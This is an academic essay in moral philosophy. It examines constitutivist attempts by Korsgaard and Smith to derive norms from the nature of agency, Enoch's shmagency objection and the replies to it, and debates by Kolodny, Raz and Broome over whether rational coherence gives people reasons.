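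Korsgaard considers a similar case in a footnote. If the particularistic willer says "I am the one who acts on that desire", she can only mean the desire she is acting on now, so her thought has no content. But this assumes that she cannot recognize the desire as an instance of a kind. Garnett compares her to a child who wants his blanket. The child may know that it is a blanket and still not want any other, even one exactly like it. Similarly, the mother can know that she is acting on a wish to keep a child without wanting other mothers to act on such wishes.

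*Agency and Responsibility* offers a less convincing counterexample. Mary cheats on her taxes to pay for her child's medical treatment. She intends to do it only once because she is afraid of getting caught. Mary seems to be in control of herself, but Korsgaard can accept that. Cheating again would increase the risk, which is a relevant difference between the occasions, so Mary may be following a specific principle that applies to anyone in her position. Frankfurt's mother is a harder case for Korsgaard because she doesn't claim that any feature of her situation justifies her choice.

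The last step also has a gap. Schlosser notes that willing might be merely general, rather than particularistic or universal. A man who usually visits his sister on Sundays, but sometimes skips the visit for no particular reason, doesn't revise a law every time he stays at home. He is still more than a heap of impulses, because his habits and attachments give his life a shape.

These objections suggest that the argument conflates unity at a time with unity over time. An agent who followed a different, unrelated impulse every minute would hardly be one agent over a day, but that doesn't show that she is divided at the moment of any single choice. The mother in Frankfurt's example is undivided when she refuses to sign, at least in that she endorses the desire that moves her. If so, she needs a settled attitude to her own desires to be unified at that moment. A commitment about other cases might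 help to unify her life, but we would need a separate argument that she cannot act without one.

In *How We Can Be Free* Korsgaard defends a different route to the law, which she finds in Kant:

1. A rational will cannot regard anything outside itself as determining what it does.
2. The will is a kind of cause, and a cause must operate according to some law.
3. So the will must be its own law.
4. A will that no other law binds is bound only by principles that are laws because of their universal form.
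5. So the categorical imperative is the law of the will.

Korsgaard supports the first step with a thought experiment about a person who knows that a device in her brain is controlling all her thoughts today. She decides to work, realizes that the device must have made her decide this, and rebelliously goes shopping instead, then realizes that the device must have caused that too. Trying to outguess the device can't help her decide, so to act she has to ignore it and choose as if she were free. This is a good argument that deciding is different from predicting one's own behaviour. But causes can operate according to laws that nobody has adopted. The mother's refusal might follow from psychological laws even if she has willed no law, and the second step gives no reason why a deliberator has to choose one.

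### From a law to the moral law

Even if every agent must will universal laws, it does not follow that she must treat other people well. Korsgaard herself distinguishes "the categorical imperative", the rule of acting only on maxims that one can will as laws, from "the moral law", a stronger rule that allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as a basis for cooperation. Suppose two people want the same object, and one of them thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. If he universalizes this, he has to admit that the other person has a reason to shoot him, but he can consistently admit this and still try to shoot first.

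To close the gap, Korsgaard argues that reasons must be public, meaning that one person's reasons can have force for others. Her main example is Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, a socialist who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. Korsgaard thinks that he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles rather than as reasons. To be one agent over time, he would have to let the reasons of his earlier and later selves count for him now. Reasons that can be shared in this way within a life are not private.

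Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, shows the appeal of this idea. If the nobleman's wife can hold him to his plan, he can presumably hold himself to it. He should ask whether the views he will hold when he is old would be justified, rather than merely predict them, and so decide now whether he agrees with his younger or his older self.

Yet a person can do all this without public reasons. Garnett changes the example so that the young man believes every nobleman ought to give his land to his own serfs. This is a private reason in Korsgaard's sense, since it tells each nobleman only what to do with his own estate. It still commits him to thinking that he would be wrong to keep the land when he is old. A person who accepts the moral law can also be in conflict with her future self, because she may have good evidence that she will become callous and may have a duty to take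 precautions against it. So taking one's own past and future reasons seriously does not require giving the same weight to the reasons of strangers.

A unified life can also be a bad one. G. A. Cohen imagined an ideal Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, resists his impulses, reflects on them and endorses his code. Korsgaard accepts that his obligations are real, but thinks that if he reflected further he would see the value of his own humanity and give up the code. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, replies that the authority of morality then seems to depend on how much a gangster happens to reflect. Chappell raises the case of Gauguin, who may have made his life more unified by doing something wrong when he left his family to paint in Tahiti. Korsgaard could reply that this depends on which Gauguin he rightly decides is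 the real one. Chappell finds this reply appealing but doubts that it is Kantian, because it sounds more like existentialism.

In the 1999 paper, Korsgaard says that the argument from unity establishes only a formal standard, and that the content of morality has to come from further argument. In 2024 she writes that Kant still had to prove the connection between autonomy and morality. *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (2011), a sympathetic critique, accepts her account of obligation but disputes the moral theory she draws from it. In both the Mafioso and Gauguin cases, the agent is guided by a standpoint he endorses, so they are fairly good evidence that self-governance does not require autonomy in Kant's sense.

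### How anyone can act badly

If acting requires conforming to the categorical imperative, it seems that someone who violates it isn't acting. Theft and cruelty would then not be actions, and nobody would be responsible for them. Philosophers call this the problem of bad action.

Korsgaard answers that conformity comes in degrees. A house with a leaking roof is defective but still a house, and a careless builder is still building a house, though badly. In later work, Korsgaard states explicitly that an object must meet its constitutive standard "at least to some extent" to be the kind of object it is. Bad actions are therefore actions that do a poor job of unifying the person who performs them.

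One of Korsgaard's examples is Harriet, based on a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet is a free adult with normal powers of reflection, but she asks Emma what to do about every important decision and then does it. Harriet makes her own choices, so in a formal sense she governs herself, but she lets Emma run her life. Korsgaard also borrows Plato's descriptions of badly governed souls. Someone who lives for honour may be unable to surrender even when surrender would be best for the city he is fighting for. Someone ruled by prudence holds down his expensive desires until a temptation is strong enough to overcome him. Someone who follows each desire as it arises may end up like Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then enters a bookshop because a title in the window attracts him. Before he finds the book, he meets a friend and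 goes to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having his beer and in too much pain to study.

Korsgaard argues that we can't choose prudence on the grounds that it keeps most people unified most of the time, because nobody can choose to be a person who loses her unity under certain conditions. That would be a conditional commitment to one's own unity, and if the conditions arose, there would be nobody left to have kept the commitment. But someone who chooses a prudent life commits herself to prudence, not to losing her unity. She may just recognize that she might fail, as Korsgaard allows that a just person might give in under torture. In a footnote, Korsgaard mentions the objection that a consistent egoist, who aims to satisfy as many of her own interests as possible, might succeed in unifying herself. Korsgaard says that a full answer would have to examine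 whether egoism can be formulated coherently at all. The objection matters for decision theory because such an egoist could have perfectly coherent preferences.

Garnett thinks Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. Her argument against particularistic willing concerns whether a person has any principle of choice, and it is hard to see how that could come in degrees. Her answer to the problem of bad action concerns how well a principle unifies the person, which may come in degrees but needs its own argument. A thing can be unified in one way and not in another. The architect Frank Gehry designed his house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, and republics deliberately divide power among institutions, but this doesn't make the house or the republics' constitutions defective.

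Jeremy's case shows how difficult it is to say what the better kind of unity is. He does not violate the hypothetical imperative, since he gives up each end before he stops pursuing it. He also follows a universal principle all evening, which is to act on his strongest desire. He lacks commitment to particular ends, but on Plato's account the tyrant has more of that than anyone and still has the worst soul. A better principle would not have helped Jeremy either. Garnett imagines that the book was a rare present for Jeremy's father and the friend was someone Jeremy loved. Jeremy could then have made each choice for a good reason and still come home with a headache and nothing done. He is a useful example of someone who is means-end coherent at every moment but accomplishes nothing.

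Another objection concerns Korsgaard's claim that even the worst agent must be trying to perform a good action, because there is no other way to try to act. *Agency and Responsibility* replies that we praise people for trying to do right even when they fail, as we do the baseball player Roberto Clemente, who died in a plane crash while taking aid to earthquake victims in Nicaragua. If an embezzler is also trying and failing to be good, he seems to deserve similar credit. This objection misses the sense in which Korsgaard uses "trying". A builder who cuts corners is trying to build a house, and so is subject to the standards for houses, but he isn't making an effort to build a good one. Unlike Clemente, the embezzler didn't make helping people his aim.

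Pauer-Studer's objection is more damaging. She notes that evil people often plan carefully and can be thoroughly unified. She also argues that Korsgaard's defence of morality, which identifies an autonomous will with one that follows the categorical imperative, conflicts with her account of bad action, which says that people can give themselves the wrong law and so presupposes that an autonomous will can follow some other law. Korsgaard could reply that the wrong law is still a law in form. But then the categorical imperative, as something that every agent must follow, excludes only particularistic willing, and the Mafioso complies with it. If the imperative is instead strong enough to exclude his code, the argument against particularistic willing doesn't show that every agent has to follow it. *How We Can Be Free* does not remove the difficulty. Korsgaard says there that all rational agents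 are formally autonomous, but that nobody can really will autonomously to put self-love before morality, so outside influences must be partly responsible for such a choice. Her claim about self-love depends on the connection between autonomy and morality that she says Kant had yet to prove.

Pauer-Studer proposes to make the categorical imperative constitutive of morality instead of agency. She relies on the distinction between constitutive rules, which define a practice, and regulative rules, which guide people within it. On her view, a single illegal move does not end a game of chess, but a player who keeps making them has given up playing. She takes the constitutive rule of morality to be Kant's idea of a realm of ends, a community whose members live by laws they could all accept. The familiar tests, such as asking whether everyone could act on one's maxim, work as regulative rules. Someone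 who lies for profit breaks a regulative rule and remains a moral agent. Someone who rejects the idea of living by shared laws loses his identity as a moral agent, but he is still an agent whose actions other people can hold against him.

Pauer-Studer solves the problem of bad action by giving up the claim that created it, that people must be moral just because they are agents. She argues that we have good reason to join the practice of morality anyway, because others can interfere in our lives and we would be at their mercy without rules that secure mutual respect. That may well be right, but the reason looks weaker for someone powerful enough to do without other people's respect. Her argument also makes morality depend on our social situation rather than on what it takes to act.

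### Smith's ideal agent

The philosopher Michael Smith tries to derive morality from agency without assuming that agents must identify with universal principles. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) sets out Smith's argument. Smith starts from the Humean view that an action is a movement caused in the right way by a belief and a desire. He adds that anyone who understands the word "agent", like "toaster" or "burglar", knows what would make one better or worse. A good agent can know the world and satisfy her final desires, which are her desires for things for their own sake, and she uses both abilities to a high degree. An ideal agent uses them fully, in a wide range of circumstances.

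These abilities can conflict. Suppose someone wants, for its own sake, to believe that she is a good singer. If she could reliably satisfy this desire, she would believe it even against the evidence, and so would be worse at knowing the world. Smith argues that she would be more coherent if she also had a stronger desire not to interfere with how she forms beliefs, and that an ideal agent would therefore have that desire. The same conflict arises if she wants to believe *next year* that she is a good singer, so the ideal agent also wants not to interfere with her later use of her abilities, and wants to make sure she still has them then.

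This result is interesting for a Humean because it uses coherence to criticize final desires, which Humeans have usually placed beyond rational criticism. It also avoids the problem of bad action, because the ideal agent is a standard for judging agents, and someone who falls short of it is a worse agent but still an agent. However, the would-be singer could remove the conflict just as well by losing her desire to think well of her voice, and then she would not need the additional desire to restrain it. Smith needs to explain why an ideal agent should have this protective desire even if she has no desire that threatens her abilities.

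Smith then extends the concern from the agent's later self to other people, for two reasons. First, no agent can rely entirely on herself. To use her rational abilities in all sorts of circumstances, she needs other people not to interfere with them and sometimes to help her keep them. Other agents need the same from her, and Smith thinks it would be arbitrary to distinguish between relying on herself and relying on them. Second, she might change so much while working something out that the person who finished would not, strictly speaking, be her. She would still have her reasons to protect that person's abilities, so those reasons can't depend on that person being her.

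Smith uses these premises to derive two duties to all rational agents: not to interfere with their use of their rational abilities, and to help them have such abilities. Davis, who leaves aside whether the argument succeeds, shows that the duties can conflict. If a man wants to take a drug that will damage his mind, we can protect his abilities only by interfering with his use of them. Davis argues that not interfering should normally take priority.

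The extension to other people is the weakest part of the argument. An agent who depends on others needs them to want not to interfere with her, but it doesn't follow that she needs to want not to interfere with them. Davis suggests that each agent would be more secure if all agents cared about everyone's abilities, not only those of people nearby. But this compares whole groups of agents, and one member who lacked the concern could be just as secure as the rest if the others had it and did not discover that she lacked it. The argument from personal identity doesn't extend to strangers either. Whoever finishes an agent's train of thought has inherited her evidence and aims, even if that person is not strictly her, whereas a stranger has inherited neither.

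Smith could insist that these differences are arbitrary and that a fully consistent agent treats like cases alike. But consistency requires this only if the cases are alike in the relevant respect, and an agent's later self has a special role in carrying out her present aims. Korsgaard's argument has the same problem, since the Russian nobleman can be loyal to his past and future selves without being loyal to anyone else. Both philosophers give good reasons for an agent to protect her ability to think and act over time, but she can care about another person's ability to do so for quite different reasons, or not at all, without being any less coherent. This leaves open whether even the narrower standards would bind someone who did not care about being an agent.

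## Whether norms built into agency can bind anyone

Korsgaard and Smith look for standards that apply to people just because they are agents. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that this strategy cannot explain why anyone should meet those standards. He grants, for the sake of argument, that agency has a constitutive aim, which is an aim that anything must have to count as an agent. Korsgaard thinks this aim is to make oneself into a unified agent, while J. David Velleman thinks it is to make sense to oneself. Enoch's objection is meant to apply whichever of them has described agency correctly.

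### The shmagent's question

Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which closely resembles an agent but lacks the constitutive aim. A constitutivist tells it that nothing can perform actions without this aim. The shmagent answers that it is content with "shmactions", which are very like actions, and asks why it should be an agent. The argument behind this odd vocabulary runs roughly as follows:

1. The norms that define an activity give someone reasons only if she has a reason to take part in the activity.
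2. Agency is like other activities in this respect.
3. So the norms of agency give someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.
4. If that reason came from the norms of agency, it too would depend on her already having a reason to be an agent.
5. So at least one reason must come from elsewhere, and the nature of agency is not the foundation of all reasons.

Examples from games make the first premise attractive. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) describes a chess game in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should get out. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2018) describes someone who invents a game of stealing food from children and then finds that he can't stop playing. The rules determine what counts as playing well, but they give him no reason to take the food,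 even though he can't stop.

The conclusion is compatible with people having plenty of reasons, perhaps including a reason to be agents. A shmagent could accept all the usual norms of rationality and morality and deny only that their authority comes from agency. If the objection is right, the shopper who does not intend to leave may be failing by the standards of agency without yet having any reason to do better.

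### Whether agency is inescapable

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, since anyone who plays chess or gives it up is also acting. Agency is also closed under reflection. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether to play, but nobody can suspend her agency to consider whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons for action is itself an exercise of agency. People can still leave agency on purpose, for instance by taking steps to fall asleep, but someone who does this has looked for a good enough reason and then taken the necessary means, so she meets the standards of agency until she stops being an agent.

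If Ferrero is right, a shmagent who really asks for a reason is already an agent. Something wholly indifferent to reasons might make the same sounds, but it would pose no more of a challenge than a parrot trained to recite a "shmagency mantra". Enoch suggests that the shmagent could instead take part in agency under protest, as someone might play chess half-heartedly. Ferrero answers that a person forced to play at gunpoint can go through the motions without trying to win, but she can't merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself an intentional action.

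This is a good reply to the shmagent as a character, but the character may not matter. In a later paper, which Paakkunainen discusses, Enoch imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write papers. Her position is awkward, but her argument might be sound, and other people who write papers would still have to answer it. Paakkunainen also doubts that only agents can ask the shmagent's question. A being that thought but never acted could understand what reasons for action are and wonder whether agents have a reason to be agents.

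Ferrero does not claim to have shown that the standards of agency give agents reasons. He says that constitutivism disarms this sort of sceptic rather than refuting him, and that agents can still ask whether they have reason to be agents. He finds the answer "no" paradoxical. An agent who discovered that she had no reason to be one ought to stop responding to reasons immediately, but if she stopped because of her discovery, she would be responding to a reason. So his argument explains why an agent can't exempt herself from the standards of agency by announcing that she doesn't care about them, but not why those standards give her reasons when the rules of the food-stealing game give its trapped player none.

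### Authority without inescapability

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop relying on inescapability, because agency is easy to escape. People do it whenever they fall asleep. Anyone who leaves agency intentionally has to act first, but this doesn't make agency inescapable. Someone leaving an office also has to do something in it first, such as standing up, and can still leave.

Silverstein's own reply depends on who is asking. An agent who asks whether to remain an agent is asking an ordinary question, such as whether to take a nap, have a third martini, or throw herself on a grenade to save her comrades. The norms of agency apply to her question, and sometimes they will require her to stop being an agent. If the constitutive aim were pleasure, for example, this might happen often, because people who pursue pleasure too deliberately tend to miss it. This doesn't undermine the norms,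 since a rule can require people to leave the territory it governs and still have authority over everyone there. If something that isn't an agent asks why it should become one, Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense, because it can't act for reasons, just as a sleeper can't wake up for a reason.

On this view, the norms of agency have authority because a reason for action just is a consideration suitably related to the constitutive aim of action. No further norm requiring agents to respect such considerations is needed, so agents can have other reasons without first having a reason to be agents.

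Silverstein supports this by arguing that only something that can reason its way to an action can have reasons to act. But that shows at most that all reasons for action are reasons for agents, not that the nature of agency settles which considerations are reasons. Paakkunainen makes a similar point with a chess player who will lose her home unless she loses the game. She has to decide on a move while playing chess, but the rules and aim of chess don't settle what she has most reason to do. Likewise, someone who thinks suffering is bad whatever anyone aims at will say that agents discover some reasons that agency did not create.

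Paakkunainen's own reply is that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. A reason from outside agency would not help a theory that traces all reasons to agency. If the reason came from agency, constitutivists would have to explain how, as they do for every other reason. And if there is no such reason, the others may be unaffected. She compares reasons with colours. A hundred objects can be red because of how their surfaces reflect light, without any further red thing to explain their redness. Similarly, a hundred considerations could be reasons because of facts about agency, without a further reason to be an agent.

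This is the most convincing of the three replies, because it shows that the chess comparison cannot settle the matter. Games may fail to create reasons because of something peculiar to games. But constitutivists still have to explain why agency is different, and Paakkunainen offers only a sketch:

1. Reasons for action are the considerations that good deliberation takes into account.
2. Good deliberation is deliberation that does well by the constitutive standards of agency.
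3. So reasons for action are the considerations that deliberation takes into account when it does well by those standards.

Many philosophers would accept the first step. The second is much more controversial, because deliberating well as an X is often different from simply deliberating well. A jewel thief deliberates well *as a jewel thief* when he gives the right weight to alarms and guards, but he may be ignoring excellent reasons to leave the jewels alone. Paakkunainen suggests that constitutivists could defend the second step by describing agency on independent grounds and then showing that good deliberation by agents of that kind matches our firmest judgements about what people have reason to do. If agency involved little more than taking effective means to one's ends, good deliberation would match those judgements poorly, since a skilled torturer might deliberate perfectly. A richer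 account of agency would be more likely to match them, but it would be harder to show that everyone who acts is an agent in the richer sense.

### Thin and rich agency

The philosopher Evan Tiffany turned this difficulty into a charge of equivocation. *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) presents his charge as follows. Constitutivists rely on a thin idea of agency when they argue that nobody can opt out, but on a rich one when they derive norms. A thin agent can act for reasons and consider what to do, while a rich agent has some further commitment, such as Korsgaard's commitment to the categorical imperative. Somebody who asks why she should be an agent shows that she is a thin agent, but not that she wills universal laws, so she can still ask why she should be a rich agent.

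Ferrero's defence seems open to this charge. He argues only about a general concept of agency that philosophers with different theories can accept, and he admits that it may be too thin to yield substantive norms. Those would have to come from a more specific conception, such as Korsgaard's or Velleman's. He also considers a shmagent who says that others may reserve the word "agency" for self-constitution, but that he gets on well without it. Ferrero replies that this shmagent is only defending a rival conception of agency, which does not threaten constitutivism in general. The shmagent's position still threatens any attempt to derive norms from self-constitution.

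Leffler thinks Tiffany begs the question against Korsgaard, who says that nobody can act without a commitment to the categorical imperative. If she is right, there are no thin agents of the relevant kind, so people can't start as thin agents and take on the commitment later. Leffler's objection is fair, but we can test Korsgaard's claim by looking for things that seem to act without the commitment.

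A squirrel is a useful test because it pursues goals, burying nuts and taking another route when a dog is in the way, without ever asking itself whether nuts are worth having. Ferrero's argument doesn't apply to the squirrel because it neither asks for reasons nor gives them. Silverstein says that squirrels have no reasons for action because they never act for a reason, though he acknowledges that some philosophers of action would disagree. Korsgaard thinks that instincts serve animals as principles. But the squirrel has not adopted its instincts as laws, so it is not autonomous in Kant's sense.

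The squirrel can still fail by the standard of its own goal, for example if it holds a nut over soft soil, with nothing to distract it, and never digs. And if none of its supposed goals ever led it to do anything that might achieve them, it wouldn't have goals. So a tendency to take means to one's ends fits the definition of a constitutive requirement even for an animal that can't reflect, and it requires much less than Korsgaard's idea of agency.

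### Other kinds of mind

Constitutivists could dismiss the squirrel as too simple to be a counterexample, so Leffler imagines shmagents as intelligent as we are. His Martians act on ordinary pairs of beliefs and desires. They notice that some things are pleasant and others painful, treat some facts as more important than others, and reach conclusions about what to do. Universal laws play no part in their psychology. His Saturnians are equally sophisticated but are moved by "besires", single states that both represent the world and motivate their behavior.

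If Korsgaard is right about agency, Martians and Saturnians are not agents, so her theory gives them no reasons. Yet they seem to have reasons just as we do, and they can sensibly ask whether they should become agents. Constitutivists might say that these creatures have reasons of some other kind. Leffler answers that he can add details until a Martian's deliberation resembles ours as closely as anyone could require, and that a theory of reasons should explain both in the same way. Silverstein would object that this reopens the question of what agency is, which Enoch had promised to leave alone. The objection is fair to raise against Enoch, but it does not help Korsgaard, because either Martians are agents and agents don't have to will universal laws, or Martians are not agents and her theory leaves out a great deal of intelligent, deliberate behaviour.

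Another defence is that rich agency is worth having, so it doesn't matter that we could do without it. Leffler replies that whatever makes an agent's norms valuable may support slightly different norms equally well. In *Rationality, Shmationality* (2024), he supposes that the categorical imperative is valuable because following it makes people happy. Following the golden rule might make them just as happy. And if a murderer came to the door every Tuesday to ask where a friend was hiding, and the categorical imperative forbade lying to him, people would be happier if they followed it every day except Tuesday.

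Leffler then uses both objections against coherence requirements. Some philosophers explain means-end coherence by the nature of intentions, but Martians and Saturnians also need to take means to their ends, and they may have no intentions in the relevant sense. Others explain it by the value of planning or self-governance. Leffler asks why that value should support a requirement of means-end coherence rather than one of means-end coherence *except at 2:00 am on Tuesdays*. Someone who followed the second rule would behave almost like everyone else and get almost all the same benefits. She would do better if a burglar threatened to kill her family unless she was incoherent at that time.

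The Tuesday rule is a serious problem for anyone who says that incoherence is always a fault *because* coherence is valuable, but less of a problem for the requirement that already applies to the squirrel. Suppose the follower of the Tuesday rule is in a burning house at 2:00 am on a Tuesday. She intends to get out and believes she must now decide to take the stairs, but she doesn't decide to. Her rule permits this, and the exception might be worth having because of burglars, but she is still failing by the standard of her own goal.

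This simpler requirement also applies to the Martians and Saturnians. Leffler considers basing means-end coherence on desires, but objects that Saturnians have none. However, a besire sets a goal just as a desire does, so we can state the requirement in terms of goals, whatever kind of state sets them. He also describes creatures that take means to their ends only because their desires draw their attention to the means, not through a separate rational capacity. This makes them responsive enough to have goals, and they too can fall short of those goals.

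### Which requirements survive

We can now sort the requirements by how much agency each of them needs.

| Requirement | What it applies to |
| --- | --- |
| Generally taking means to one's goals | Anything that pursues goals, including the squirrel |
| Not pursuing two goals in ways that defeat both | Anything that pursues more than one goal |
| Means-end coherence in its full form | Agents with intentions and beliefs about what they must now intend |
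| Enkrasia | Agents who can judge what they ought to do |
| Acting only on universal laws | Rich agents, if Korsgaard describes them correctly |
| Protecting other people's rational abilities | Rich agents, if Smith's derivation works |

The first two requirements apply to any agent that has goals. The next two need only thin agency, plus intentions or judgements about what one ought to do. Anyone who seriously asks whether to be an agent is likely to have both. The last two need rich agency, but people can deliberate about what to do without it. None of these requirements obliges an agent to rank all its possible goals on a single scale.

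A standard can apply to an agent without giving it a reason to comply. A thin agent would have a reason to be coherent only if something like the second step of Paakkunainen's sketch were true, and the jewel thief shows how much argument that step still needs. Leffler allows that a more modest constitutivism might survive if its norms were meant to bind only the great majority of human beings rather than every possible agent. Most people make plans and judge what they ought to do, so the requirements that go with planning and judgement would apply to nearly everyone, though only because people happen to be agents of that kind.

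## Whether coherence is only useful

The shopper fails by the standard of her own goal as long as she doesn't intend to leave. Niko Kolodny accepts that she is irrational, but in his 2005 paper "Why Be Rational?" he denies that this gives her any reason to change. On his view, coherence may often accompany things worth having, but we have no reason to be coherent for its own sake.

### Kolodny's argument

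The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some coherence requirements are narrow-scope, so someone who has one attitude must form a particular further attitude.
2. If people had a reason to comply with such a requirement, an attitude could justify itself.
3. Whatever the scope of the requirements, nothing else looks like a suitable reason to comply with them.
4. The pressure people feel to be coherent comes from their beliefs about their reasons, so we can explain it without assuming that they have a reason to be coherent.
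5. So we should not accept that people have a reason to be coherent as such.

*Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles* (Daoust 2023) has an example that helps with the first two steps. Luke knows that a terrifying flock of turkeys is on Quincy Street. Suppose he believes that this is decisive evidence that the street is unsafe, but he has not yet concluded that it is. He can reason from his belief about the evidence to the belief that the street is unsafe, but not in the other direction, because the absence of a belief gives him no premise. Kolodny infers that rationality requires Luke to form the missing belief, and not just to avoid holding the first belief without the second.

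Suppose that Luke has seen only a pigeon and wrongly takes this to be decisive evidence of danger. If he has a reason to comply with the narrow requirement, he has a reason to believe that the street is unsafe just because he thinks he has one. This is the same bootstrapping problem that arose for Ava, the environmental activist, and the wide-scope reading is meant to avoid it. In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) writes that Kolodny's arguments do not convince him. But wide-scopers still have to explain what reason there is to avoid the combination.

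Daoust sets out why Kolodny finds no good candidate for a reason to be coherent. Reasons for a belief normally bear on whether it is true, and Luke cannot tell which of two beliefs is false just from the fact that they conflict. Coherence might instead be like a bribe, which makes a belief worth having without making it more likely to be true, but Kolodny denies that anyone can reason from a bribe to a belief. Worsnip, who restates the challenge in his 2021 book, adds that coherent attitudes do not seem valuable in every case. Counting coherence as a reason would also count the same evidence twice. If Luke already has decisive evidence that the street is unsafe, he gains no further support for believing it because the belief would make him coherent.

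Worsnip agrees that coherence is not a reason for or against a particular attitude. He thinks it instead settles which combinations of attitudes people should consider. Someone planning her day might weigh seeing Maria against going to the park with friends, but she would not consider a plan to both go to the park and not go. This is a plausible description of deliberation, but the example doesn't show much about the authority of coherence, because nobody could carry out the excluded plan anyway.

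Kolodny calls his explanation of the felt pressure the Transparency Account. If Luke believes his evidence is decisive, it seems to him that he has a decisive reason to believe the street is unsafe. When we tell him that he would be irrational not to believe it, we are describing how his reasons look to him. He feels pressure from the turkeys, or from the pigeon, rather than from the thought that he is incoherent. An apparent reason feels the same as a real one to the person who has it, so the account explains why rationality seems to have authority even if it has none.

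The Transparency Account works well when people have beliefs about their reasons, but they don't always. Talia may know that counting the grass in her garden is worthless. She then doesn't believe she has a reason to count, so no such belief can push her to keep track of the total, and the account does not explain what is wrong if she doesn't.

### Raz on means and ends

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, raises similar doubts about means-end coherence. He argues that philosophers have confused reasons for taking the means to an end with the irrationality of people who don't take them. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes his objections as special cases of Kolodny's broader worries.

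Raz holds that reasons for taking means do not depend on a person's ends. Someone with an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career, so that feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends. She still has a reason to buy food for the child. But a man whose end is to kill an innocent person has no reason to buy poison.

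Yet people who don't take the means to their ends do seem irrational, whatever those ends are. Raz describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer to get it, but says that she has no intention of ever making one. Broome and the philosopher R. Jay Wallace would say that rationality forbids this combination without giving her a reason to make an offer. Raz thinks this doesn't work if the prohibition is supposed to give her a reason of any kind. Consider the would-be poisoner again:

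1. Suppose he has a reason either to give up his intention to kill or to buy the poison.
2. Buying the poison is one way of doing what this reason supports.
3. People have a reason to do what would satisfy a reason they have.
4. So he has a reason to buy the poison.

The third step is open to question. If a reason to post a letter is also a reason to post it or burn it, then by the same reasoning someone who ought to post a letter has a reason to burn it. Raz avoids this by denying that a reason to do one thing is automatically a reason to do that thing or another. Wide-scopers can instead deny that a reason to satisfy an either-or demand supports both ways of satisfying it, especially when one of them is murder. So the argument doesn't refute wide-scopers, but it shows that they can't avoid the unwanted reason just by moving the word "requires".

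Raz's own explanation, adapted from Bratman, is that the car buyer has an executive defect. Her capacities are not working properly, which makes her less effective as an agent. Clumsy people are also less effective without being irrational, so Raz restricts the point to the capacities people use to recognize and respond to reasons. He argues that none of these capacities is specific to means and ends. A teacher who believes he ought to care about teaching well, but does not, shows weakness of will in adopting ends. If he does care but never comments on his students' essays, he shows the same weakness in taking means. Dithering can likewise stop people from choosing an end or from pursuing one. Raz concludes that there is no distinct norm of instrumental rationality.

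This argument supports the claim that the failures have common causes better than it supports the claim that they break no distinct standard. We can know that someone has missed a train without knowing whether weakness of will or dithering made her miss it. Similarly, anyone who knows the car buyer's intentions and beliefs can see that they don't fit together, without knowing what went wrong in her deliberation.

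Raz also denies that she has a reason to repair the result. He thinks there is no reason to avoid even contradictory beliefs as such. A person who finds a contradiction among her beliefs learns that at least one of them is false, but she probably already knew that some of her beliefs were. If she suspends all the beliefs involved, she may lose several true ones. Philosophers faced with the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, don't usually give up every principle that leads to it. Raz allows that finding a contradiction within a small set of beliefs may help someone locate a mistake, which gives her a reason to investigate but not always a reason to change her mind.

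### Useful dispositions and single acts

An obvious defence of coherence is that it helps people achieve things. Broome tries to turn this into an argument that rationality is normative, meaning that whenever rationality requires someone to do something, this fact is a reason for her to do it. Other reasons could outweigh it, for example if having contradictory beliefs would prevent a war. He also considers the weaker claim that whenever rationality requires something, there is *some* reason to do it. He is inclined to believe the stronger claim but can't find a proof of either.

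A direct argument from usefulness fails because coherence sometimes does harm. In Broome's example, a person ought to sell his car but mistakenly believes that he ought not to. If he is coherent, he will intend to keep the car and will probably keep it, so he would do better to act against his own judgement.

Broome therefore considers the rational faculty, the dispositions and abilities that cause people to satisfy many of the requirements. A faculty that made exceptions for cases like the car would be better, but humans could not have one, because it would depend on complicated facts about the world. So the rational faculty is plausibly part of the best available means of achieving much of what people ought to achieve. To show that its value depends on its effects, Broome imagines a "quirky" world in which people who believe whatever comes into their heads, and do whatever they feel like,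 achieve more of what they ought to achieve than rational people do. It seems wrong to say that people in that world ought to be rational.

Even if people ought to have the faculty, it doesn't follow that they have a reason to satisfy each requirement, because a reason to have something is not, in general, a reason for everything it causes. If someone ought to take a drug for a serious disease, and the drug makes her unsteady on her feet, she still has no reason to be unsteady.

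A disposition also gets its value from many occasions. Suppose that people who act on their own judgement do the right thing nine times out of ten, and that people who ignore their judgement do the right thing only half the time. The disposition to act on one's judgement is clearly better, but the nine successes don't make the tenth act any better. People usually can't tell in advance which act will be the mistake, so they have a good reason to trust their judgement each time. But this reason comes from the reliability of their judgement, not from the value of coherence. It also disappears when someone can recognize an exception, as she could if Leffler's burglar threatened to kill her family unless she was incoherent.

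Broome also looks for an argument that does not depend on causes. Being *fully* rational logically includes satisfying every requirement, so if people ought to be fully rational, perhaps they have a reason to satisfy each one. He has some doubts about this inference, because someone who ought to buy paint and decorate her kitchen may have no reason to buy the paint if she is never going to decorate. His main objection is that usefulness does not support full rationality. Nobody can be fully rational, and if we imagine impossible agents, one who broke the requirements in cases like the car would achieve more than a fully rational one.

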